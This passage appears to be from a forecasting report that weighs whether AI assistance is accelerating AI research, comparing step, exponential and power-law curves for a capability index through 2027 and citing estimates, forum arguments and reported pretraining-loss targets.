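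Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so doubling the pace without more compute means methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments are equally important, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so this takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also became harder to find during the fast year, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

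In the same calculation, ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new, faster rate. AI could therefore cause the whole speed-up and still produce only a steeper straight line in the index, rather than a blow-up. Cotra nevertheless thinks the gains could compound, and says a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI's help caused the speed-up. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress on the ECI in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have done it, and the usual explanation is reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models show no change then but a similar doubling in late 2025. Perhaps the same technique simply reached Anthropic later. Each company has sped up once, and neither has sped up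 twice, as compounding would require. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that Anthropic's figures also fit a jump with the first of its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would leave less for AI's help to explain.

### Telling the curves apart in 2027

AECI has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, roughly double the earlier rate. Three kinds of growth in effective compute could produce these two yearly averages. The index could have switched to a steeper linear trend in October 2025, which would mean that effective compute is now growing as a faster exponential. The index could be growing exponentially, which would make effective compute grow as a double exponential. Or effective compute could be following the power law, in which case the two averages imply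 a blow-up in May 2027. The table shows how far the index would rise after October 2026 in each case.

| Growth in effective compute | Rise in 3 months | Rise in 6 months | Rise in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exponential | 7 points | 15 points | 29 points |
| Double exponential | 11 points | 24 points | 58 points |
| Power law | 16 points | 50 points | infinite |

Up to October 2026, the first and last of these curves never differ by more than about 3.5 points. On Epoch AI's index, the error for a single model is typically about plus or minus two points, and each company releases only a few leading models a year. A step and a blow-up therefore fit a short acceleration almost equally well. But by April 2027 the curves would be 35 points apart, far more than any plausible error. If each point takes 15% more effective compute, a rise of 50 points in six months would require a thousandfold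 increase, which is a good reason to expect the power law to fail before then, even if it has held so far.

The November model gives only a little early evidence. 机器之心 reports that it scored clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, but one large improvement fits all three curves. Several models in a row, each further above the straight line than the last, would be much harder to explain as a step.

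overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months at the rate METR measured for 2026, but would take more than three years at the earlier rate. Reaching 0.69 quickly would count against gw's prediction that the backlog soon runs out. It would not by itself distinguish a blow-up from a faster exponential, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how far 0.69 is from the floor.
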